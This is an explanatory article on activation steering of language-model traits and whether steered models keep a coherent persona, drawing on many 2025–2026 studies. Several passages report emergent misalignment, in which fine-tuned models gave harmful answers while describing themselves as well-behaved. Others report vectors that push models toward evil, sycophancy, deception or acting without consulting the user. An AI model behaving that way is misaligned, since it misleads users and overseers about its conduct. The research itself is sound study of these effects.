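# Does steering a single character trait give a language model a coherent persona or a fractured one?

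## What is trait steering, and what would make the result coherent?

Trait steering is a way to change a large language model's character while it writes, without retraining it. A trait is a behavioural tendency that can be described in a word or a line, such as agreeableness, honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researcher finds a pattern in the model's internal numbers that goes with the trait, then adds or subtracts that pattern as the model produces its answer. The method grew out of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Alexander Turner and colleagues described an early version in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023).

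Suppose someone steers a model towards altruism and has it play the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. The steered model might write warmly about kindness and then give $10. Or it might give $60 and then describe itself as selfish in a questionnaire. In both cases the trait has increased by one measure, but it is unclear whether the model has an altruistic character. Sun and Zhang (2026) found in *Persona Vectors in Games* that what a steered model says can be inconsistent with what it chooses.

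A model's persona is the whole character it presents, including its traits, values, manner and account of itself. A coherent persona shows the steered trait across contexts, and its words, actions and self-description agree. A fractured persona shows the trait in some contexts and lacks or contradicts it in others. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models with about 4 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training sets). The strongest commercial models may behave differently.

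### Finding the direction of a trait

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, a list of numbers called an activation represents the token. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to its values, and after the last layer the model turns the result into probabilities for the next token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba used in many steering experiments, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation, according to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026).

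Researchers usually assume that a concept such as altruism corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many numbers in that list, rather than to a single number. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering needs it to hold only roughly.

The usual way to find the direction is by contrast. Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the process for any trait that has a description in plain language, in work that Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, reused the recipe and give its details:

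1. Write five pairs of opposing instructions. For sycophancy, one instruction tells the model to please the user even at the cost of accuracy, and its partner tells the model to put accuracy first even if that means disagreeing.
2. Put 20 questions that tend to bring out the trait to the model under each of the ten instructions, which gives 200 answers.
3. For each answer, average the activations over all its tokens at a given layer. Then average over the answers written under the trait instructions, and separately over the others.
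4. Subtract the second average from the first.

The result is the steering vector, v:

v = mean(trait present) − mean(trait absent)

Subtraction works because whatever is common to a pair cancels, as *SYNC* (2026) explains, and the two halves share the same question, language and model. But subtraction also keeps everything that differs systematically between the halves, whether or not it belongs to the trait. If the sycophantic answers are also longer and contain more exclamation marks, then v includes length and exclamation marks too. One precaution is to match the two halves beforehand. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 pairs of sentences per trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure.

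A model may also ignore its instructions, and answers that don't show the trait make the average less representative of it. Sun and Zhang therefore had a second model score every answer from 0 to 100, and kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats this kind of filtering as necessary to get a meaningful direction.

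The "trait absent" instructions can describe the opposite trait. Izawa and colleagues call these instructions "neutral", but for the trait "evil" they ask for compassion and care for humanity. The resulting vector runs from kindness to cruelty, so adding it should reduce kindness as well as increase cruelty. A vector meant to capture a single trait may therefore already combine two.

### Adding the vector

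To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activation at a chosen layer while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the steered one, and α is the steering strength. A positive α steers the model towards the trait and a negative α away from it. Izawa and colleagues add the vector at every token of the response, using layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for most traits.

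Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of 3,584, with h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5. Then αv = (3, 4), and h′ = (5, 5). The projection on v measures how far an activation points in the trait's direction. Since this v has length 1 (0.6² + 0.8² = 1), the projection is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Steering raises it from 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 to 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, an increase of exactly α.

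The activation's component at right angles to v, along (0.8, −0.6), is 1 both before and after steering, so at this layer the intervention has moved the activation only along the trait's direction. But the remaining layers now process (5, 5) instead of (2, 1), and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that this difference will make the model more altruistic without changing anything else.

Steering strengths from different papers are not comparable, because researchers scale their vectors differently. A strength of 5 could have a mild effect in one paper and ruin the output in another. *Persona Non Grata* uses vectors of length 1, as in the example. Sun and Zhang keep the raw difference between the averages, whatever its length. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) scales its vectors so that a strength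 of 1 moves an activation by the average gap between, say, honest and dishonest answers.

Steering also tests whether a vector affects the trait it is meant to represent. When Anthropic's researchers added the "evil" vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts; the sycophancy vector produced flattery, and the hallucination vector produced made-up information. These results are evidence that the vectors cause the behaviour, not just that activations correlate with it. But they cover only written answers, which are also what the vectors were derived from, so they don't show how a steered model would act when dividing money.

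### How fine-tuning differs

The more established way to change a model's character is fine-tuning, which here means training it further on examples that show the trait. For each example, the training program compares the model's predictions with the example's answer, token by token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. The set of examples can be small. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) used 50 per trait. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to save computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones.

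Fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, so the model produces different activations with nothing added at run time. In Ostermann and colleagues' analogy of a moving object, fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path. Because steering is applied at run time, setting α to 0 restores the original model, whereas full fine-tuning is hard to undo.

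A different contrast matters more for coherence: steering with a fixed α adds the same vector whatever the conversation is about, while the effect of changed weights depends on the incoming activation. A tax question and a love letter therefore get the same push from steering, but training can, in principle, instil a trait on one subject and leave another alone. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) makes a related point mathematically. A layer passes on its input plus its own contribution. Fine-tuning alters only the contribution, while steering acts on the whole sum, so the two methods can express different functions.

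The same push can have different effects on different prompts, because the later layers respond to the sum of the push and the activations already there. Those activations differ between the tax question and the love letter, so steering doesn't necessarily give the more uniform persona.

### What a judge can and cannot see

Because experiments can produce thousands of answers, experimenters usually use a judge, a second language model that scores how strongly each answer shows a trait. The judge receives the question, the answer and a description of the trait, and returns a number from 0 (not present) to 100 (strongly present). Izawa and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They averaged the scores it might have given, weighted by the probability of each, which yields a finer score than a single reply.

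They also compared the judge with three people, who saw pairs of answers and picked the one that showed more of the trait. The people and the judge agreed 92.8% of the time. The pairs were easy to tell apart, though, because one answer in each had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The result supports using a judge to tell a strong trait from a weak one, but it gives much less reason to trust a difference between scores of 75 and 65.

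A more basic limit is that the judge evaluates one answer at a time, so it can't detect contradictions between answers. A model that scores 100 for altruism on half the questions and 0 on the other half has the same average, 50, as a model that scores 50 on every question. The average therefore doesn't distinguish a fractured model from one that is mildly and steadily altruistic.

### Five senses of coherence

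In papers on steering, "coherence" usually means only that the text is readable. Herbster and colleagues define it as linguistic quality (fluency, structure and grammar) and score it separately from the trait. Sun and Zhang use the same judge prompt as Izawa and colleagues, under which coherence means that the answer makes sense as a reply to the question. A completely wrong answer can still get full marks if it is "something a mean person might say". *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods by the trait score each reaches at a coherence of 80 out of 100.

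This measure is better called fluency. Fluency matters because an answer that is babble shows no character. But a model could score 100 for fluency on every answer while being generous in one and greedy in the next, so a claim that a method "preserves coherence" is normally about fluency, not the persona. The measure also varies slightly between papers. The shared prompt gives its top mark only to answers without hallucinations, so a model steered towards hallucination can lose marks for showing that trait. It would not lose them under Herbster and colleagues' definition, which is purely linguistic.

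Some recent work uses "coherent" to describe the character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) calls models "coherent-persona" when what they do matches what they say about themselves.

Coherence can also mean that the same trait appears across topics and settings. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) illustrates this with personas created by prompting rather than steering. The researchers put ten personas through three games, each with its own story, and correlated each persona's behaviour in one game with its behaviour in the others. A correlation of 1 would mean the same behavioural profile every time. The "confident, decisive" persona was fairly consistent in a Llama model, with a correlation of 0.73, but not in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, where the correlation was −0.15.

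Steering can make a model drop its role even while it strengthens a trait. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) reports that changing one internal number in Qwen3.5-4B made a character warmer or more distant. The effect was larger when a prompt gave the model a character to play than on ordinary assistant tasks, but steering sometimes made the model step out of that character.

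A coherent persona can still behave differently in different settings. An honest doctor speaks differently to a colleague than to a frightened patient, but she still has one personality. Variation counts against a persona's coherence when the setting gives no reason for it. Someone has to judge whether there is a reason, because a correlation can't show that.

A coherent persona's choices should also match its words. The altruist who writes about kindness but hands over only $10 may be fluent and equally warm on every topic, and still fail this test. The say–do gap is the difference between how strongly a trait shows in the wording and how strongly it shows in the choices. Such a gap is plausible because the contrast method averages activations over the text of answers, most of which is explanation and tone, so the vector may capture how altruists talk better than how they decide. Sun and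 Zhang found the clearest gaps when they steered forgiveness. A judge that scores the whole answer can easily miss these gaps because persuasive wording raises the score.

A persona's self-report, meaning how the model describes its own traits in a questionnaire or when asked directly, should also match its behaviour. This differs from the match between words and choices, because a model can argue for generosity in a game, act generously, and still disagree with the statement "I am generous". Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* by having a persona describe itself once and act twice, in a set of fixed choices and in open answers.

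Weckauff and colleagues found models that pass one test and fail another. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on narrow sets of harmful examples, which can cause emergent misalignment, or broadly harmful behaviour well outside the area of the examples. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, so the trait had spread across topics. But when these models had to choose which of two descriptions fitted them better, they picked the well-behaved AI every time. Self-report can, however, follow behaviour closely after this kind of training. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between the two.

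Ordinary models, which nobody has steered or fine-tuned towards a trait, are a poor standard of coherence. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' self-reported traits were stable but did not consistently predict their behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) examined nine models more closely and found that their self-descriptions were unrelated or inversely related to human ratings on every factor except verbosity. A steered model that misdescribes itself may have done so before it was steered, so only a comparison with the unsteered model can show whether steering made the problem worse.

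Perfect agreement between self-report and behaviour would be an unfair demand, since people don't achieve it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.40, equal to the average in human studies, when the model answered and acted in the same session and the questions came from the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological model of people's intentions towards particular acts. Answers to questions about the Big Five, the broad personality traits of standard psychology, did not predict behaviour. The paper also tested whether behaviour repeated between sessions, and found that implicit bias did almost perfectly, honesty did partly, and sycophancy did not. If a model's sycophancy varies between sessions, no fixed self-description can match it, so some failures of self-report come from inconsistent behaviour across settings.

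The last sense concerns spillover, the changes in other traits that come with raising the targeted one. Hunter and colleagues measure it by subtracting a trait's score in the original model from its score after they have raised a different trait. In a coherent character, these changes would make sense to an observer. Someone who becomes much more agreeable will probably also become more patient, and it would be puzzling if they became more spiteful.

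Engineers tend to want a steering method to change its target trait with little spillover into unrelated behaviour, and ideally none. Ostermann and colleagues list this precision, which they call specificity, among the virtues of a method for changing models. But it may also make the resulting persona less coherent. A person who became far more honest but went on flattering everyone exactly as before would seem more like two characters than one who had changed.

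It is also unclear by whose standard a pattern of traits should count as intelligible. Hunter and colleagues used human psychology as the standard for fine-tuned models. It predicted part of the spillover, but not that training for cooperation would make models less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Yet the three models they tested resembled one another much more closely than they resembled people. The models' traits may be related in a regular way that differs from the human one, and an observer who expects a human character could mistake that for a fracture.

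## Why might changing one trait change the whole character?

There are at least three explanations for what happens to the rest of a model's character when steering raises one trait. The model may switch to a different kind of character and take on that character's other traits (persona selection). Each trait may have its own direction, so that one can change without the others (separate dials). Or steering may change something simpler than a trait, such as tone or a readiness to agree, which then affects the scores for many traits (shallow features). Persona selection gives the most reason to expect a coherent persona from steering one trait, and shallow features give the least.

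### Persona selection

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) names an idea it credits to earlier writers. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Predicting what a forum user or a character in a novel will write is easier with some representation of that person's beliefs, goals and temperament, so the model learns to imitate many characters. Post-training, the later training on conversations between a user and an assistant, then makes some of these characters more likely to be the one who answers.

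*The Persona Selection Model* formally describes pretraining as producing a probability distribution over characters the assistant might be. Each later training example counts as evidence, raising the probability of characters who would have given that answer and lowering the probability of the others. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation affect which character responds.

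Persona selection explains emergent misalignment and other surprising results of fine-tuning. For instance, training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to answer as if it were the nineteenth century and the US had only 38 states. The subjects are unrelated, but, as Marks and colleagues put it, "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly harmful, but not if the user's message in each training example explicitly asks for such code. This difference is hard to explain if the flawed code itself causes the harm, because the code is the same in both cases. Persona selection explains it because someone who writes flawed code on request may just be following instructions.

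Models' internal features also provide evidence. Some features are active on pretraining text in which people are sycophantic or sarcastic. When researchers add these features to the assistant's activations, the assistant behaves the same way. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased, because features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) complicates the theory. It reports that assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble after fine-tuning only on third-person stories about those characters. These stories aren't direct evidence of who the assistant is, so resemblance alone may be enough to transfer a trait.

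### A worked example

Suppose a model can answer as one of two characters, a diplomat or a critic, with these invented numbers:

| Character | Starting probability | Chance of a warm, agreeable answer | Chance of praising a weak essay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplomat | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Critic | 50% | 30% | 10% |

At the start, the chance that the model praises a weak essay is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%. Now add one piece of evidence, an agreeable answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the diplomat becomes

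(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

and the chance of praising the essay rises to 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 47.5%. The evidence concerned only agreeableness, but flattery went up by 12.5 percentage points because the diplomat does more of both. (This assumes that the two behaviours are linked only through the choice of character.) If both characters praised weak essays equally often, flattery wouldn't have moved. And however much evidence of agreeableness arrives, flattery can't rise above 60%, which is the diplomat's own rate.

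A model that gives the diplomat a 75% probability can still have a fractured persona. If it in effect picks a character at random for each conversation, users will meet the diplomat in about three conversations out of four and the critic in the rest. The character would be coherent within each conversation but not across them. Persona selection allows for this, and Weckauff and colleagues point out that it doesn't predict how coherent the resulting persona will be.

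Steering adds a vector rather than evidence, but Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that the effect is similar. The argument is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of one character divided by the probability of the other. In the example the odds start at 1, and the agreeable answer multiplies them by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and their formula is

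log odds = b + aα + cN^k

Here α is again the steering strength, b is the starting log odds, and N is the number of examples of the persona in the prompt. The constants a, c and k come from fitting the formula to data, and k is below 1, so each further example adds less. Steering therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the prompt.

Multiplying the odds by the same factor can change probabilities by very different amounts. Tripling the odds raises a probability of 50% to 75%, but raises a probability of 1% to only about 3%. A steered trait could therefore be obvious on one question and almost invisible on another, even if the character behind the answers is not fractured.

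Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with personas such as "psychopathy" and "narcissism". They put up to 128 examples in the prompt, steered at various strengths, and measured how often the model's yes-or-no answers matched the persona. The formula's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it had a 0.98 correlation with the model's behaviour. This is good evidence that the formula describes how behaviour responds to steering and examples, but the vector, examples and questions all concerned the same trait, so the experiment doesn't show that changing one trait changes another. The derivation also assumes that different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, the same assumption that underlies the view that traits can be adjusted separately.

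### Separate dials

In the simplest version of the separate-dials account, an activation is a sum of directions, one for each concept, all at right angles to one another. Steering would then change one trait and leave the rest of the model's character the same.

Real directions may overlap a little. Suppose the vectors for agreeableness and patience both have length 1, and the projection of one on the other (their cosine similarity) is 0.2. A push of 5 along agreeableness then also moves the activation by 5 × 0.2 = 1 along patience. So the account allows some spillover, but the spillover should be proportional to the overlap and should reverse when the steering does. Hunter and colleagues compared the forecasts of a similar hypothesis and its rivals with the behaviour of fine-tuned models.

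However, perpendicular directions don't guarantee independent behaviour. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B while it worked as an agent that could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Yap made vectors for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a largest cosine similarity of 0.086, but that figure is hard to interpret because most of them belong to different layers. All five made the model ask for help less often, even the deference vector, whose label suggests the opposite.

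### Shallow features

Yap concludes that the five vectors mostly changed one thing, the model's readiness to act rather than ask. Part of this result may come from the scoring, which counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, even if it did nothing at all. The persistence and risk vectors mainly stopped the model from asking questions, without making it do anything else instead. The other three made it more active in different ways, so their labels were partly accurate, though they overstated the change. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the model's tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches.

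The way researchers build a vector can produce the same problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve reasoning about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If the model's mistakes are concentrated on one of those two answers, subtracting failures from successes produces a vector that favors an answer label. Adding that vector could raise the model's score without improving its reasoning.

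*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found, for five traits in two models, that vectors pointing in quite different directions could have the same effect on behaviour. So a vector that makes a model's answers more agreeable may not represent agreeableness.

Shallow features can also create apparent spillover by influencing the judge's scores. If fine-tuning for agreeableness teaches a model to write longer, warmer answers, and the judge gives such answers higher scores for patience, the model will seem to have become more patient. Hunter and colleagues tested a forecast based on this mechanism too.

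### How consistent are people?

If steering turned a model into a different character, we would expect its traits to correlate roughly as they do in people. Hunter and colleagues report that in people, honesty-humility, a trait that combines sincerity, fairness and modesty, correlates at about −0.40 with narcissism and −0.45 with spitefulness. These correlations are strong for personality research, but a correlation of −0.40 means that one trait accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other (0.4² = 0.16). Many people depart from the pattern, so a model that rose in honesty-humility and stayed just as narcissistic would be unusual but not incoherent.

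People also behave differently in different situations. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that broad traits predict behaviour poorly, because measures of the same trait in different situations seldom correlated above about 0.3. His critique started the person–situation debate, over whether character or circumstances explain more of what people do. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, though neither seems to give a reason to act differently. Defenders of character either challenged such experiments or revised the idea of a trait to account for the situation.

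In 1995, Mischel himself and Yuichi Shoda proposed an influential revision, in which a personality consists partly of stable if–then patterns. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) gives the example of someone who becomes anxious under stress and more outgoing in company. Similarly, one manager might be warm with clients and curt with staff, while another is the reverse. Their average warmth may be identical, and each is inconsistent across situations, but people who know them can predict how each will behave.

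*Personas Are Not People* (2026) expresses a similar view as an equation:

behaviour = stable level + response to the situation + noise

It cites a study of Reddit posts in which 72 to 74% of the variation in 26 traits was within individual people rather than between them, though that figure includes measurement noise. The same study found that language models prompted with personas failed to track changes in context, so a model can also be too uniform to resemble a person.

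A steered model can therefore behave differently across contexts and still have a coherent persona. Steering might raise its stable level of agreeableness without changing how it responds to the situation, so it would still be much less agreeable with a bully than with a friend. Some situations also keep a trait from showing. Bold and timid drivers both stop at a red light, and a model asked to multiply 7 by 8 has little chance to be agreeable. If the model behaved differently each time it faced the same situation, that would be better evidence of fracture.

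### Which observations would separate the accounts?

Suppose steering for agreeableness also makes a model more sycophantic. An agreeable character might well flatter people, so persona selection predicts the change. But a vector that simply makes the model say yes would have the same effect, as would two overlapping dials. A lack of spillover is ambiguous too: the trait may have its own dial, or the two traits may be unrelated among the characters the model has learned. More specific predictions are needed:

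| Observation | Persona selection | Separate dials | Shallow features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which other traits change | Those that go with the target trait in the learned characters | Those whose directions overlap with the vector | Those whose tests reward the same tone, agreement or action |
| Effect of stronger steering on them | Levels off at the new character's own rates | Grows with the overlap until the text breaks down | Follows the tone, agreement or action, even where it doesn't suit the character |
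| A steered kind model has to give a blunt warning | It gives the warning | It gives the warning, unless bluntness overlaps with unkindness | It softens or omits the warning |

The warning is informative because kindness and a gentle tone usually occur together, but here they call for different answers. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) used the same principle to test a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each topic, the user stated one opinion and, in a separate conversation, its opposite. A vector that removes only sycophancy should leave the model willing to agree that the Earth is round, while one that pushes towards disagreement in general should reduce all agreement equally. Agreement fell by 89% where the model had been agreeing with both sides, and by 14% where the user stated correct facts. Both rates had started above 90%. The vector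 therefore reduced more than sycophancy, but it didn't reduce all agreement equally.

Researchers can run a different test with fine-tuning by choosing which layers to train. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five open models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how far the behaviour spread to other subjects. It generally spread less when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three, even when the models had learned the original behaviour equally well. If training examples worked purely as evidence about a character, the choice of layers shouldn't matter. But sycophancy spread to new subjects almost completely whichever layers they trained, so the best explanation may differ between traits.

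Persona selection is the hardest of the three to refute, because its defenders can explain a contradiction by saying the model portrayed its character badly. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 denying that 3 + 5 = 8 and then correcting itself within the same answer. Their best guess is that the model was trying to portray a character with contradictory traits and failing. That may be right, but the same explanation would cover almost any fractured persona. To test the theory, researchers have to say in advance which traits should change together and by how much. Hunter and colleagues did this for fine-tuned models and judged persona selection "directionally correct" but far from a complete explanation.

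## How strongly can a trait be steered before the answers break down?

Raising the steering strength, α, makes a model's answers show more of a trait up to a point. Beyond it, the trait score falls because the model no longer writes sentences that could show any trait. A test of whether a steered persona is coherent has to use strengths below that point.

### The dose curve

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours at different steering strengths in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours fell into five groups: personality traits (the Big Five), misalignment behaviours such as sycophancy and deception, archetypes such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and style cues such as double spacing. They made a contrastive vector for each behaviour, added it at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and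 had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, fluency and relevance to the question.

As steering strength increased, the trait score rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Fluency and relevance fell steeply from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths, so the answers had already lost some quality by the time the trait score peaked.

Archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks. Personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier, and public figures did worst. A few formatting cues kept improving with more steering. This ranking is less certain than the inverted U, because personality traits averaged a trait score of 90.8 in the same paper and archetypes only 67.1, which is hard to reconcile with the curves. Bas and Novak also warn that the judge may score caricatures higher than subtle portrayals, so the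 peak of a curve may show the most exaggerated version of a character rather than the most convincing one.

Fluency also depends on whether steering adds or removes a trait. Chen and colleagues, who automated the contrast method, had mostly subtracted vectors to suppress traits. Izawa and colleagues used the method to both add and remove traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fluency fell sooner and more steeply when they added a trait than when they removed one, probably because malicious or manic answers are further from the text these models normally write.

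The breakdown often looks like an exaggeration of the trait. When people checked Izawa and colleagues' judge, they noticed that the less fluent answers tended to have whole words in capitals and no line breaks, especially when the trait was passion, humour or sycophancy. Herbster and colleagues found that steering for compassion at strengths of 4 and above lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, whereas steering for honesty did not change their length.

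### Why strong steering drowns out the prompt

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically what happens as α grows. Before a model chooses its next token, it rescales the final activation to a standard size and converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × norm(h + αv + R)

Here norm is the rescaling, W is the matrix that does the conversion, and R is what the later layers add in response to the steering. R stays bounded, so as α grows, αv outweighs everything else inside the brackets. The scores then depend only on v and not on the prompt, which has its influence through h.

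The two-number vectors from the first section show how quickly this can happen. Suppose two prompts have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8), and we ignore R. Rescaled to length 1, the activations are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), which are easy to tell apart. With α = 100, the rescaled activations become (0.61, 0.79) and (0.60, 0.80), so the model would give nearly the same answer to both prompts.

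As steering strength increases, most words associated with the trait become more likely and then less likely, while a few keep rising in probability and displace the others. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered real models towards sycophancy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "brilliant", "superior" and "impeccable".

They also derived what steering costs. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text, and for small α it rises by approximately

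½Vα²

where V depends on how unevenly the vector favours some next tokens over others. Because the formula has no term in α alone, a little steering costs almost nothing, but doubling the strength quadruples the cost. That leaves a range in which a trait can become visible before the damage does. The researchers found the predicted U-shape around zero in eleven language models. At high strengths the cost levelled off, as it should once the output has stopped depending on the prompt.

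The proofs concern a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and has a separate set of words for each concept. In that model, the overall probability of the trait's words never falls as α increases. Real models sometimes departed from this because a full stop or a dash became the most likely next token and the text degenerated, which would help to explain the downward half of the inverted U. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes a geometric explanation of the breakdown rather than deriving one. In this explanation, training prepares the later layers for activations from a limited region, and strong steering pushes activations out of it.

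The strength at which a word peaks also depends on the prompt, so the same α can be too weak for the tax question and too strong for the love letter. Researchers should therefore try several strengths before taking a trait's absence from some answers as a sign of fracture.

### What ability tests miss

Researchers often check for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but it detected damage poorly in Izawa and colleagues' experiments. Except when they steered for hallucination, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text had broken down. Scores on an instruction-following test fell modestly, but only after fluency had collapsed. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question needs only a letter, while small errors can build up over the hundreds of tokens in an essay.

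*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measures how much a behaviour can be changed within a fixed limit on lost test performance. Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, up and down in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which gives 56 cases. For each case, Raj looked for the steering strength that had the largest effect without lowering the score on any of three multiple-choice tests by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then repeated the measurements at that strength on new questions.

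| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Of these, cases that held up on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effect on behaviour nearly always carried over to the new questions. When a setting failed, it was usually because it exceeded the limit on lost ability, although Raj notes that a 1-point limit is so tight that sampling error could account for some of the failures. The effects were modest, with the chosen settings shifting the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour by about 12 percentage points on average.

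Even within the limit, steering reduced other abilities. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written working, fell by 10 points on average. The test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

When the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two options, only sycophancy changed as intended. On a scale from 0 to 4, its average score was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. Steering that works on multiple-choice questions about a trait can therefore fail to control that trait in ordinary writing.

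### Comparing methods at equal fluency

Stronger steering increases a trait but reduces fluency, so a trait score is hard to interpret on its own. If one method reaches a trait score of 90 at a fluency of 50, and another reaches 70 at a fluency of 85, the first may simply be steering harder. Comparing methods at the same numerical strength doesn't help either, because the scales differ between studies. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), answers turned to gibberish beyond a strength of 0.4, while Bas and Novak's lowest setting was 1.

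*Steer Like the LLM* instead compares methods at the same fluency, using a measure called "trait alignment at coherence 80". The researchers look for the strength between 0 and 10 at which a method's fluency averages 80. They test the midpoint, keep the upper half of the range if fluency is above 80 and the lower half otherwise, and repeat until they are close. They then interpolate the trait score between the nearest results on either side of 80.

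On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the usual difference between averages had a mean score of 49.8 by this measure across evil, sycophancy and hallucination. A vector trained to reproduce the activations that a prompt for the trait causes scored 87.9, and a version that also learned how hard to push at each token scored 99.1. The researchers had noticed that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences, and hardly at all at others. A constant push disturbs every token equally, including those where the trait isn't relevant.

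The choice of 80 as the minimum fluency can affect which vector scores higher. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the usual vector was slightly ahead of the trained one at that minimum, 74.8 to 73.5. When the minimum was instead the fluency of prompted answers, the trained vector led 50.5 to 34.8. A full curve of trait against fluency is therefore more informative than a single point.

### Steering only a few attention heads

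Izawa and colleagues suspected that fluency suffers because of where researchers add the vector. Researchers usually add it to the running total that passes from layer to layer, which carries everything the model has computed so far, including facts, grammar and the topic. The team looked for a narrower target among the attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens.

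They first found the layer where the trait's direction changed abruptly and then settled, which was layer 20 in the Qwen model and layer 14 in the Llama model. Then they calculated how much each attention head in that layer contributed to the trait vector. In each model, the same three heads contributed most for all six traits they tried, including evil and humour. When they switched off the leading heads in the Qwen model while prompting it to show a trait, the trait score dropped sharply, but fluency and MMLU scores held steady.

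Steering just those three heads kept answers much more fluent for a given amount of the trait. To compare methods, the researchers averaged the highest trait score available at each fluency level from 80 upwards. For humour in the Qwen model, this average was 17.8 with the usual method and 60.7 with the three heads. Steering the heads was best in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered adding and removing traits in both models. The exceptions included adding the harmful traits to the Llama model, where steering a different site worked better. Larger models may also need a wider search, because heads of this kind were spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

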